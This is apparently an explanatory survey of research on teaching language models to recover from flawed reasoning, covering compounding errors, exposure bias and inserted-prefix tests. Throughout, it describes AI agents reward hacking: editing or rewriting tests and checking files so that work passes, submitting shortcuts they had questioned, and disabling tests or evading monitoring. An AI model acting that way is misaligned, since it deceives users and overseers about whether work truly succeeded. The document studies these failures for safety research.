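# Teaching language models to recover from their own bad reasoning without reinforcing it

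## The problem and the basic terms

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer a question or take an action. Sometimes that reasoning goes wrong early, such as when the model misreads a number or settles on a way of cheating. Recovery training is meant to teach a model to abandon such reasoning partway and still reach an acceptable result. A model can practise this only if its training includes bad starts, but training generally makes a model more likely to write the kind of text it trains on. In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) raise the concern that a model trained on school mathematics solutions containing wrong steps and their corrections might learn to write the wrong steps.

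### How a model writes, and how training changes it

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given any text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software running the model draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The part of a response written so far is called the prefix, and everything the model writes next depends on it. In ordinary generation, the model cannot delete the prefix. Ye and colleagues point out that a model that has begun a step it cannot yet compute is unable to erase the sentence. It can only write more text, such as an admission that the step was wrong.

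A model's chain of thought is the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts. A question-answering model usually produces one chain of thought and then one answer. An agent is a model that can use tools, such as a file editor. It alternates between reasoning and acting, so a bad plan may have consequences well before the task ends.

Developers change a model's behaviour by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its probabilities. In supervised fine-tuning they supply a prompt $x$ and an example response made up of tokens $y_1, \ldots, y_T$, and they adjust the parameters $\theta$ to reduce the next-token loss:

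$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. A token to which the model assigns a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, while one with a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6, so training adjusts the probabilities of unlikely tokens most strongly. The formula does not distinguish good tokens from bad ones, so if an example contains an error and then a correction, reducing the loss raises the probability of both. *Reflective Recovery* (2026) uses a loss mask to restrict the sum to the correction while keeping the error as context.

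Reinforcement learning needs no example response. The model writes several responses to the same prompt, and a grader, which may be a program or another model, gives each one a reward. The update then raises the probability of the tokens in responses that scored above the group's average and lowers it for those that scored below. In the version that Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, use, the size and direction of the push on response $i$ depend on its advantage:

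$$a_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1, \ldots, R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1, \ldots, R_G)}$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward for response $i$, and $G$ is the number of responses in the group. If two of four responses earn 1 and the other two earn 0, the mean and the spread are both 0.5, so the advantage is +1 for the responses that earned 1 and −1 for those that earned 0.

Every token in a response shares the same advantage. When the model opens a response with a bad plan, drops it and ends well, the update therefore reinforces both the opening and the ending, making them more probable in similar situations. When a response opens badly and fails, the update makes that opening less probable. Overall, a bad opening becomes less probable only while responses that begin that way score below average. Training therefore discourages bad openings less as the model gets better at recovering from them.

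### Mistaken and misaligned reasoning

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to make a failing test pass. (A test is a short program that checks whether other code behaves as it should.) The agent first plans to edit the test so that it passes whatever the code does (event A), then notices that the edit would hide the bug (B), and fixes the code instead (C). Here, saying that a model plans or notices something means only that it writes text to that effect.

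Event A is a case of misaligned reasoning, meaning reasoning towards an end, or by a means, that the model's developers or users would reject. If the agent had instead blamed the wrong function for the bug, its reasoning would have been mistaken, meaning that it contained an error of fact, logic or calculation. The two can look alike from outside because both leave the bug in place. However, the agent earns the reward if it rewrites the test so that it passes, but not if it repairs the wrong function, because the test still fails.

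*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) defines this difference precisely. Models solve arithmetic puzzles in one file while a second file checks the result, and they can edit both files. A response gets a proxy reward of 1 if it passes the check, and a true reward of 1 only if it solves the original puzzle. Reward hacking occurs when the proxy reward is 1 and the true reward is 0. The ordinary training described above uses the proxy reward, so it may strengthen a misaligned plan because that plan passes the check.

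Mistakes are also easier to study than misaligned reasoning. Ye and colleagues chose machine-generated mathematics problems because a program could insert errors into the solutions and correct them with complete reliability. It is harder to write a program that inserts an intention to deceive and confirms that it is gone. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether findings about mistakes hold for misaligned reasoning.

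### Avoiding, noticing and correcting

Avoiding, noticing and correcting an error are separate abilities, and a model can have one without the next. For example, a coding agent might be able to edit a test in a way that would hide a bug. It avoids the error if it never plans the edit. If it plans the edit but then writes that this would hide the bug, it has noticed the error. It corrects the error only when it drops the plan and repairs the code.

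Ye and colleagues found that models learned to detect errors much more easily than to correct them. They trained models on correct solutions only, then used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal states, to test whether those states showed that a step was premature. The probe was 99% accurate across all possible steps. When the model had just made a wrong step, the probe detected the problem about 60% of the time. Light fine-tuning was enough for detecting errors but not for correcting them.

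Agents clearly show this gap too. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven agents small data-modelling tasks, each with a planted shortcut that inflated the visible score and failed on hidden data. The judges classed 57.1% of runs as reward hacking. Among the runs that both judges flagged, six of the seven agents each showed awareness of the shortcut in at least 88% of cases, though awareness was defined loosely enough to include presenting the shortcut as a clever success. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explicitly questioned the shortcut's validity in 34.7% of its hacking runs and still submitted the result. Asking agents to reflect did not help. The hacking rate was 56.3% when they had to record a judgement of each experiment's validity and 55.6% when they did not.

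### Why training on bad starts may be necessary, and may backfire

The argument for recovery training assumes that models sometimes start badly. There is ample evidence that they cheat on tests. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered software tasks so that the tests contradicted the written instructions and a model could pass only by cheating. GPT-5, then a leading model, passed 76% of the tasks in one set and 54% in another. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, November 2026) reported that nearly every frontier model tested still searched for the answer to a hard coding problem instead of deriving it, for instance by looking through the project's history for the official fix, even though the environment did not contain the answer. Both experiments created conditions that encourage cheating, and rates in daily use are far lower. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the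 wild* (Zhang, 2026) found severe evasion of monitoring or review in 1.9% of sessions in a public collection of real coding work. Some of those agents reasoned that they should not disable tests and then disabled them.

A model trained only on good reasoning has no examples of what to do after a bad step. All its training prefixes are sound, but some of the prefixes it generates are not, a mismatch called exposure bias. This answers an objection that Ye and colleagues themselves raise, that training directly on correct steps could make bad starts so rare that recovery hardly matters. According to *Self-ReSET* (2026), early safety training failed to generalise because reasoning models inevitably enter unsafe states, and their training had included only benign reasoning.

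Peng and colleagues gave four models a set of harmful requests and made them continue from the first 200 words of a different, unsafe model's reasoning. The average share of safe responses fell from about 58% to 37%, a relative drop of 36.4%. This shows that these models tend to follow a bad start, but not that clean training text was the cause. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which commonly rewards only the final response, could leave the same weakness.

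The remaining premise is that training a model on bad text may make it more likely to produce such text. Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned models on 15,599 puzzle solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, which sometimes cheated when it could not find a correct solution. About 1.2% of the solutions were cheats. Cheating stayed near zero after fine-tuning alone. During the reinforcement learning that followed, however, several models learned to cheat that had not done so without the fine-tuning. One reached a cheating rate of 96%, in nearly every case by rewriting the checking file. Susceptibility varied considerably, and Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero throughout. Each cheating example ended in the cheat, so the experiment does not show what happens when the bad text ends in a correction.

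An experiment posted on the forum LessWrong, *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, is closer to that case. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems that each included one incorrect test, and told it to pass the tests even if that meant special-casing the code. They discarded every response that did so, then trained the model on the remaining honest responses with the instruction removed from the prompt. Although every training example ended in honest code, the model cheated more after training. The chains of thought in the training data may explain this. Half mentioned the tests, 32% included a stated intention to pass them, and a few considered a workaround before writing the correct solution.

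In the example's terms, training had apparently made A more common even though each response ended at C. The researchers did not train on the code without the reasoning, so it is unclear whether the reasoning caused the effect. The result also depended on the starting model. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated often, cheated less after the same training, though still more than when the instruction stayed in the prompt. A model already prone to bad plans may have little left to learn about making them and more to learn from the honest endings.

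### The arithmetic of recovery

Whether recovery training pays depends on two changes that can work against each other. The probability that the agent goes through the whole sequence of planning to edit the test, noticing the problem and fixing the code is

$$p(A)\,p(B \mid A)\,p(C \mid A, B)$$

where the vertical bar means "given that". The product of the last two terms is the correction rate, the share of bad plans that the agent puts right. The first term, $p(A)$, is the onset rate. Bad plans that go uncorrected then occur at the rate

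$$p(A)\,\bigl[1 - p(B \mid A)\,p(C \mid A, B)\bigr]$$

For now, we assume that the agent always fixes the code once it has noticed the problem, so $p(C \mid A,B) = 1$. The figures below are invented for illustration.

| | Tasks with a bad plan | Bad plans noticed | Tasks with a corrected plan | Tasks with an uncorrected plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 20% | 1% | 4% |
| After training, onset doubled | 10% | 80% | 8% | 2% |
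| After training, onset quadrupled | 20% | 80% | 16% | 4% |

In the middle row, training has halved the harm while doubling the number of bad plans. By the last row, the agent fails exactly as often as before, but successful recoveries have risen from 1% of tasks to 16%. Counting only recoveries would therefore show a sixteenfold improvement.

It is generous to assume that an agent always corrects the problems it notices, as the agents in the experiment by Prasad and colleagues show. If the agent acts on only half of what it notices, the rate of uncorrected plans is 4.5% before training and rises to 6% afterwards with onset at 10%. The break-even onset rate falls from 20% to 7.5%. A modest increase in bad starts can therefore cancel out a large increase in noticing if the agent does not act on what it notices.

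A study of recovery must therefore report both the onset rate and the correction rate, before and after training. The usual safety score measures neither, only how often the outcome is bad. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reported in December that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gamed its task in 0.8% of test scenarios run by the safety firm Gray Swan, against 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The gap between the models is real, but a rate of 0.8% could come from an agent that plans to cheat 1% of the time and corrects a fifth of those plans, or from one that plans to cheat 40% of the time and corrects 98% of them. The second agent is riskier, because it would cheat more often on a task where the problem is harder to notice. Tests that start every run from a bad prefix fix the onset rate at 100%, so they measure only correction.

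Onset also needs a definition. The labelling instructions in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) distinguish passages where a model commits to a hack from passages where it only considers one, including those where it argues against the idea. Counting consideration as onset raises both the onset rate and the correction rate without any change in what the agent finally does. In the running example, A is a commitment because the agent has decided to edit the test.

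Some researchers already measure the two kinds of rate separately. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models played a series of text games with a memory that carried over between games. The researchers recorded when each model first hacked a game and how often it hacked again afterwards. Models often needed several games to find the hack, but once they had used it, they almost always used it again.

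## Whether small errors compound over a long answer

The need for recovery training depends partly on how an error affects the rest of the answer. A model can make an error at any token, so a thousand-token answer gives it a thousand opportunities. A low error rate does little harm if errors don't affect what follows, but if each error makes the next more likely, the same rate could ruin most long answers unless the model has learned to recover.

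Compounding error occurs during generation, when an error at one step makes errors at later steps more likely. Exposure bias, by contrast, comes from training on prefixes that differ from the ones the model generates. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Error Propagation in Neural Machine Translation*, use the term "error propagation" for compounding error and note that researchers often mention it together with exposure bias, although the two are different. The coding agent from the earlier example has exposure bias if its training transcripts never include a plan to edit the test. Its errors compound if making that plan leaves it more likely to misreport the edit to the user.

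A mismatch between training and use doesn't always make errors compound. An agent might have no training on bad plans and still drop the first one it makes. Errors can also compound without any mismatch. Someone who has made three arithmetic slips on a page will probably make a fourth, so a model that predicts human text accurately should assign a higher probability to errors after earlier errors. It then continues a bad prefix badly because it learned from similar text that more errors follow. Training on more bad prefixes would help in this case only if corrections followed them.

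### The quadratic bound

The classical result on compounding errors comes from imitation learning, in which a learner learns a skill by copying an expert. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, is supervised learning on the expert's recorded actions. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri et al., 2022) shows that ordinary next-token training is a form of behaviour cloning, where the prefix is the situation and the next token is the action.

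*An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) illustrates the problem with a driving game. A program learned to steer from screenshots of a human's driving. Its error was about as low on new screenshots of the human's driving as on the training ones, so it had not simply memorised the training set. But when the program drove, it failed three or four times a lap, and more recordings did not fix this. Sooner or later it steered slightly wrong, the car left the middle of the road, and the screen showed a view that the human had almost never produced.

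Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how badly small errors can compound. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average probability per step that the learner acts differently from the expert in situations the expert reaches. The task lasts $T$ steps, and the penalty at each step is at most 1.

Up to its first departure from the expert, the learner is in situations the expert would also have reached, so the measured error rate applies. Adding the error probabilities over $T$ steps shows that the learner departs at least once with probability at most $T\varepsilon$. After that, it may be in situations where nobody has measured its error rate, and in the worst case it gets every remaining step wrong, at a cost of up to $T$. Multiplying the two gives the bound

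$$J(\text{learner}) \le J(\text{expert}) + T^2\varepsilon$$

where $J$ is the expected total cost. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, a learner whose errors did not compound would make 0.1 errors per run, or one in every ten runs. The bound allows 10 per run, a hundred times as many.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that some problems do reach this limit. Suppose the learner departs from the expert on the first step in 10% of runs and would never do so later. Its average error rate over 100 steps is still 0.001. If it cannot recover from that first error and the whole run is spoiled, the expected number of spoiled steps is 0.1 × 100 = 10. If the same risk is spread evenly over the run, the expected number is about 4.9, because a later error has fewer steps left to spoil.

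Errors add less to the total cost when they can be repaired. Ross and colleagues define $u$ as the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. It is a small constant if the expert can recover within a few steps, but may be as large as $T$ if the damage is permanent. A learner with error rate $\varepsilon$ in the situations it reaches incurs an extra cost of at most $uT\varepsilon$, which is 0.5 in the example if $u = 5$. Ordinary cloning does not guarantee that error rate because it trains only on situations the expert reaches, whereas DAgger collects the expert's advice in situations the learner reaches.

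Bagnell suggests reading $T$ as how long one mistake can propagate, rather than as the number of decisions in the task. On that reading, a very long answer poses little danger to a model that usually corrects its errors within a few steps.

Cloning can also avoid the quadratic penalty without any repair. One factor of $T$ comes from allowing each step a cost of up to 1. Many tasks are judged on a single outcome, such as a right or wrong final answer, so the total cost of a run is at most 1. The extra cost is then no more than the probability of ever departing from the expert, which is at most 0.1 in the example.

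The other factor comes from measuring errors one step at a time. The next-token loss adds up log-probabilities over a whole demonstration, so minimising it limits how often the learner departs from the expert anywhere in the run. Suppose the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and its behaviour is one of $N$ behaviours the learner could adopt. After $n$ demonstrations, the probability of any departure is of order $(\log N)/n$, which doesn't depend on the length of the task as long as $N$ doesn't grow with it.

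Language models meet these conditions only in part. People do not always continue the same text in the same way, and the guarantee weakens from order $1/n$ to order $1/\sqrt{n}$ when the expert being imitated acts partly at random. A model may also be unable to imitate human writers exactly, however much of their writing it is trained on. The theory therefore does not settle how much errors compound in practice, but it does show that imitation error need not always grow quadratically with the length of the answer.

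### The argument that long answers must fail

In a simpler and better-known argument, the machine-learning researcher Yann LeCun has claimed that autoregressive models, which write one token at a time, are doomed. If each token has a probability $e$ of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, an answer of $T$ tokens is correct with probability $(1-e)^T$, which shrinks towards zero as answers get longer. The slide quoted in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* includes the condition "assuming independence of errors".

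Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates that the chance of a correct answer halves about every 70 tokens when the per-token error rate $e$ is 1%, and about every 700 when it is 0.1%. Miranda accepts the algebra but questions its assumptions that the error rate is constant, that errors are independent, and that no error is ever repaired.

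Despite its reputation, the formula contains no compounding in the sense defined above, because it assumes the model errs at the same rate whether or not it has erred before. Its pessimism comes from treating a single error as fatal. With an error rate of 0.001 per step, about 90% of 100-step runs contain no error whether or not errors compound, because compounding affects only how badly a run goes after its first error.

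To see what repair does, suppose that a model is either on track or off track at each step. An on-track model goes off with probability $e$, and an off-track model returns with probability $r$. If it starts on track, the probability that it is on track after $t$ steps is

$$p_t = \frac{r}{e+r} + \frac{e}{e+r}(1-e-r)^t$$

When $r = 0$, this reduces to $(1-e)^t$. When $r > 0$, the second term shrinks toward zero as $t$ grows, leaving the first. The table uses $e = 0.01$.

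| Repair rate per step | On track after 200 steps | On track after 1,000 steps | Average time off track |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | below 0.01% | never returns |
| 0.01 | 51% | 50% | 100 steps |
| 0.05 | 83% | 83% | 20 steps |
| 0.2 | 95% | 95% | 5 steps |

With a repair rate of 0.2, the model is off track only about 5% of the time in the long run, however long the answer. The long-run odds of being off track are $e/r$, the error rate divided by the repair rate, so quadrupling both rates leaves the odds unchanged, as with onset and correction earlier.

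A run can end on track even if the model made errors along the way. Only 13% of 200-step runs are free of errors, regardless of the repair rate. These errors hardly matter in a mathematics problem where only the final answer counts, because the model can correct a wrong line later. But if an agent has already acted on an error by deleting a file or sending a message, the error can matter a great deal, because correcting the reasoning later does not undo the action.

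Miranda proposes fitting both models to the success rates of real systems at different lengths. The systems would include a verifier, a program that checks each step so that the language model can go back and try again. If the model with repair fitted better, the exponential formula would be a wrong description of such systems, even though its algebra is correct.

The forum post *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”* includes a debate about whether models can learn to repair their errors. A commenter defending LeCun's argument gives the example of a model that writes, midway through a chess analysis, that a queen has been captured when it has not. Chess books don't contain that mistake, the commenter argues, so the model has no example of what to write next and carries on as if the queen were gone. Teaching it to recover would, in the commenter's view, require a dataset of model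 mistakes and human corrections, and that dataset would have to be many times larger than the internet. The reply in the post is that training need only cover small deviations, since a model that corrects these will seldom reach large ones.

Another participant argues that written reasoning already refutes the claim, because a model can write down a wrong estimate and then revise it. The defender concedes this point about factual errors but maintains that the text still drifts, because any lasting difference between a model's habits and those of human writers makes its text exponentially less probable as human writing the longer it gets. The calculation is sound, but it does not establish that the text gets worse. Someone who always writes "however" where most people write "but" also produces long texts that are very improbable by the average writer's standards, without making any mistakes.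 The text gets worse only if new steps stop making sense given what came before, and that has to be measured.

Even without repair, accuracy may fall more slowly than the formula predicts, because some tokens matter much more than others. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that correctness depends on a small number of decision points. If only 20 of 200 tokens can ruin an answer, and each does so with probability 0.01, 82% of answers survive, compared with 13% if all 200 tokens could ruin it. How fast accuracy falls with length depends on how quickly the number of decision points grows. If that number stops growing, accuracy stops falling. In the running example, the agent's decision to edit the test is a decision point, while the wording of the sentence that announces it hardly matters. Counting tokens is therefore a poor way to estimate the risk of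 a misaligned plan.

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) rejects the assumption that errors are independent. In its account, the internal state of a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, differs slightly from the ideal at each token, and the model writes a wrong token when that difference passes a threshold. The differences at successive tokens are related, so one cannot simply multiply the probabilities of getting each token right. The paper predicts that the chance of a fully correct output stays close to 1 for short tasks and then falls as a power of the length. If that power were 1, doubling the length of a long task would halve its accuracy, whereas the exponential formula would square it, reducing 13% to less than 2%.

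### What researchers measured in generated text

Early evidence for compounding came from machine translation, where the end of a translated sentence is often worse than the beginning. Wu and colleagues tested whether this happens because errors build up during writing. They trained some models to write translations backwards, from the last word to the first. If errors were building up, the beginning of the sentence, which these models wrote last, should have been worse than the end.

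In English-to-German translation, the backward model did better on the first half of the sentence than on the second, although it generated the first half last. It scored 7.11 on the first half and 6.45 on the second using BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with a human translation. The forward model scored 7.90 and 6.60.

Wu and colleagues then supplied the correct preceding words at every step, so that no earlier error could affect the next word. In English to Chinese with the forward model, the score rose by 1.70 for the first half and by 2.64 for the second. The larger gain in the second half is evidence that errors had propagated, but the second half remained worse even with the correct preceding words. In translations into Japanese, the second half was better in both writing directions, which they attribute to sentence structure. A drop in accuracy over a text is therefore weak evidence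 of compounding by itself, because the later parts may be harder.

The dispute continued in 2019. According to Arora and colleagues, two studies that year confirmed that exposure bias affected generation, while He and colleagues found that language models could recover by themselves, which cancelled out its effect. Florian Schmidt treated the problem as one of generalisation, or how well a model performs on text unlike its training data. Arora and colleagues objected that none of this work used a precise definition, and they borrowed one from imitation learning.

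They measured how far a model's next-token probabilities strayed from a reference model's, first after human-written prefixes and then after prefixes the model had written itself. The model was the smallest GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and the reference was a GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles. The model continued 20,000 prompts of 50 tokens each, up to a total length of 512 tokens. Total error grew almost quadratically with length, whereas it would have grown in proportion to length if errors did not compound.

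The effect was smaller than its shape suggests. When the model always chose the most probable token, total error was 61% higher than it would have been without compounding. With ordinary random sampling the excess was 39%, and with more randomness it was 25%. The quadratic bound allows an increase of up to several hundredfold for texts of this length. The reference model is also an imperfect measure of error, because it was trained on human text and may be unreliable after garbled or repetitive prefixes.

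Perplexity, the usual measure of a language model's predictions, did not reveal this compounding. Its logarithm had a correlation of 0.9997 with the average error on human-written prefixes, but only 0.40 with the error per token on prefixes the model wrote itself. A developer who checks a model only on good text may learn little about how it behaves after a mistake. Compounding also depends on the sampling method, not just on training. The same parameters produced more than twice as much excess error under one method as under another.

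### When a model's own errors stay in view

GPT-2 is tiny by current standards. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) studied much larger models on a task simple enough to separate compounding errors from the difficulty of individual steps. The prompt lists five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At each turn the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The task requires no outside knowledge or planning, and the hundredth addition is the same kind of operation as the first.

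The researchers tested Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters and told them to answer without written reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake in less than half of its attempts. A model with a constant 99% accuracy per turn would not fall below half until turn 69.

The accuracy of individual turns also fell as the task went on. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was wrong, so the decline reflected new errors rather than earlier ones carried forward.

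The decline could have happened because the conversation was getting longer or because it was filling up with mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, accuracy was still somewhat lower than at the start, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy fell further as they added errors to the history, an effect they call self-conditioning.

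Larger models stayed accurate over more turns but were no less affected by earlier errors. Three models with over 200 billion parameters, Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but all got worse as the share of errors in it rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this is a side effect of a useful skill, learning from examples in the prompt. Models do this by continuing the pattern they find there, even if it is a pattern of wrong answers. If so, errors compound because the model is good at prediction, and making it better at prediction will not solve the problem.

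The two-state calculation assumes that a model that gets back on track errs no more often than before. Self-conditioning breaks this assumption because errors stay in the context after they are corrected. If those errors raised the later error rate from 0.01 to 0.05, a model with a repair rate of 0.2 would spend 20% of its time off track instead of 5%.

By contrast, Qwen3 models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering still had stable accuracy at turn 100, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Prompting ordinary models to reason step by step did not have this effect. The researchers offer two possible explanations. Reinforcement learning may have taught the models to aim for a correct result instead of a likely continuation. Alternatively, accuracy may have held because the software removed the models' reasoning from earlier turns, so each turn began afresh.

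The reasoning traces partly support the second explanation, as they did not refer back to earlier answers. Hiding old turns from a non-reasoning model also improved its accuracy. Asking the Gemma3 models to check their previous total helped at first, but the checking used up their context sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed. Checking barely helped the Qwen3 reasoning models, which sometimes made new arithmetic errors while doing it.

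The reasoning models stayed accurate after errors in their earlier answers, apparently by not consulting those answers. An agent that has planned to edit a test cannot ignore the error as easily, because it is in the agent's current chain of thought. The experiment did not put errors there, so it does not show whether reinforcement learning also protects a model from a bad start to its own reasoning.

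Reasoning models could also go much further within a single turn. The researchers measured the longest list of numbers each model could add correctly at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 reached 2,176 numbers and Claude 4 Sonnet 432, while the large models that answered without reasoning reached no more than six. If GPT-5 never corrected an error, it must have made only about one per 10,000 additions. The final totals alone are not enough to tell whether it was that accurate or corrected itself along the way.

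Both possibilities count against the prediction that long answers must fail. Sinha and colleagues also point out that, under the exponential formula, a gain in accuracy that looks negligible on a short test can make a great difference on long tasks. Without any repair, raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% extends the length at which a model succeeds half the time from 69 steps to 693. For mistakes at least, avoiding errors is another way to make long answers reliable, besides recovery.

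Evidence from more realistic tasks is weaker. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures of agents on three benchmarks, looking for cases where the agent repeated earlier mistakes until it failed. They estimate that these made up about 20% of failures on GAIA, which tests general assistants, 33% on WebShop, a simulated shop, and 48% on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form. In one WebShop run, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. The study covered only failed runs and had no comparison runs without the earlier mistake, so a hard task could have caused both the first mistake and the later ones.

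The same difficulty arises with misaligned behaviour. In the text games described earlier, models that had found a hack almost always used it again. Their memory of the hack may have acted like the wrong answers in the running total, but they also had a separate reason to repeat the hack, because it had worked. Arithmetic errors bring no such benefit, so compounding could be stronger for misaligned reasoning than for mistakes. A test would need to vary the record of past hacks while holding their payoff fixed.

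### Scheduled sampling, an early remedy

If the problem is that models train only on correct prefixes, an obvious remedy is to include some of the model's own words in those prefixes. In 2015, Samy Bengio and colleagues proposed a way to do this called scheduled sampling. During training, the software sometimes replaces the correct previous token with one the model generated, and does so more often as training proceeds. The target remains the next token of the original text. Wu and colleagues describe the results as promising on tasks such as image captioning.

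Ferenc Huszár, a machine-learning researcher, objected in the same year that the training objective is improper, meaning that even with unlimited data, the model that scores best on it may not match the data. Suppose half the training texts read "Paris, France" and the other half "Rome, Italy". If the model generates "Rome" as the first word while training on a "Paris, France" text, the target for the second word is still "France", so training makes "France" more probable after "Rome".

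If the software always used the model's own first word, that word would carry no information about which text the target came from. The model would then do best by giving "France" and "Italy" equal probability after either city. It would learn to ignore the first word, even though the original texts pair each city with its country.

Scheduled sampling shows the model its own errors but pairs them with the continuation of a different text. This flaw is serious for recovery training, because a correction has to respond to the error the model actually made. DAgger also trains the model on its own errors, but an expert chooses what to do next from the prefix the model wrote.

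## How well models recover without special training

Recovery training is worth its risks only if ordinary training leaves models unable to recover. Reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering, often write "Wait" and change their approach, although nobody deliberately taught them to. Researchers have measured how well these models recover, mostly by having them continue from bad reasoning.

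### The inserted-prefix test

In the standard test, a researcher lets the model answer a question normally, then asks it again with a flawed passage written into the model's chain of thought and lets the model continue from there. A model that always recovered would be as accurate in the second run as in the first. In the running example, the coding agent's chain of thought would open with the plan to edit the test, and the researcher would see whether the agent carried it out.

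Inserting flawed reasoning into a model's chain of thought lets researchers test many models on the same flaw at the same point, but it measures only how well models correct bad reasoning, not how they fall into it. The inserted text usually comes from another model or from work on another question. It isn't labeled as foreign, but its wording may differ from the model's own, which could make the flaw easier to notice or harder to escape. Most companies don't let outsiders write into their models' chains of thought, so nearly all the results come from models with published parameters.

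### Recognising a bad thought and leaving it

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, inserted four kinds of text:

- uninformative thoughts, which were filler with no content specific to the question;
- irrelevant thoughts, which solved an entirely different question;
- misdirecting thoughts, which solved a slightly altered version of the question;
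- incorrect thoughts, which tackled the right question and reached a wrong answer.

The study used 2,064 questions in mathematics, science and programming. The main models had 7 to 70 billion parameters, and DeepSeek had trained them to imitate the reasoning of its larger model R1.

When asked whether these thoughts were useful, the larger models recognised irrelevant ones almost perfectly, but all the models were poor at recognising incorrect ones. Inserting the same thoughts into the models' own reasoning reduced accuracy for every kind of thought, in the worst case by 92% of its original value. The comparison somewhat favours recognition, because the researchers told the models which flaw to look for. Even so, a model that can recognise that a passage is about photosynthesis rather than polynomials should not need much help to drop it.

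Larger models were worse at recovering from short irrelevant thoughts, which contained only the first tenth of a solution to another question. The smallest model scored about 1.3 times as high as the largest. The same tendency appeared in two other model families, and also when the inserted text was a harmful request. Yang and colleagues read 30 of the largest model's failures and found that it had continued with the wrong question in 28. In 29, it had stopped at least once to re-examine its work, but only to check a detail. Phrases such as "let me check" are therefore weak evidence that a model is reconsidering its overall direction.

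Telling the models to look out for mistakes had almost no effect. Adding "But wait, let me think again" to the end of the inserted text raised accuracy by 15 to 34 percentage points for incorrect and full-length misdirecting thoughts, but accuracy still reached only about half its normal level at best. These thoughts were complete solutions, often with a final answer, so to recover, the models had to reconsider a problem that already appeared solved.

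### Strong models that are easily distracted

*Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (Li and Goyal, 2025) tests whether a model can recover when a distraction interrupts its own sound reasoning. Li and Goyal took a question the model had answered correctly and cut its chain of thought at one of five points, from the very start to 80% of the way through. They then inserted the first fifth of the same model's reasoning about a different question, introduced by "Wait. Let me think". Recoverability is the share of runs that still end in the right answer. Distractions written by other models gave similar scores, which suggests that unfamiliar wording was not the main difficulty.

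To compare 15 models fairly, Li and Goyal used questions that every model had solved in all eight of its normal attempts. After the distraction, average accuracy fell from 100% to 74.9% in mathematics and to 59.1% in coding. Models differed greatly, as these mathematics results show.

| Model | Ordinary benchmark average | Recovery, all positions | Recovery, distraction at the start | The same, with the model's first paragraph kept |
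|---|---|---|---|---|
| AM-Thinking-32B | 82.6% | 33.4% | 16.5% | 55.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.0% | 71.8% | 32.5% | 75.0% |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 72.3% | 69.8% | 21.0% | 74.5% |
| LIMO-32B | 67.3% | 29.3% | 18.0% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 59.9% | 98.4% | 97.0% | 100.0% |

The model that scored highest on the benchmarks was the second worst at recovering, while a model with about a twentieth of its parameters recovered almost every time.

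Distractions at the very start of the reasoning did the most damage. Reasoning models usually open by restating the question, and Li and Goyal suspected that this anchors the rest of the reasoning. Keeping the model's original first paragraph helped most models considerably, even though the question was already in the prompt. Some of the failures therefore look more like losing track of the task than accepting bad reasoning. An agent that plans to edit a test still knows its task, so a good score here would not show that it could drop such a plan.

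### When only one step is bad

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, object that the set-up of Yang and colleagues resembles an attack on the model, because it includes none of the model's own reasoning. They started from correct chains of thought by nine open models and disturbed them at points between 10% and 90% of their length. Most of the disturbances affected a single step. Some added a faulty calculation or an invented mathematical fact, while others inserted random characters or a paragraph from Wikipedia. The model then continued its own chain eight times, and it passed if at least five continuations reached the right answer.

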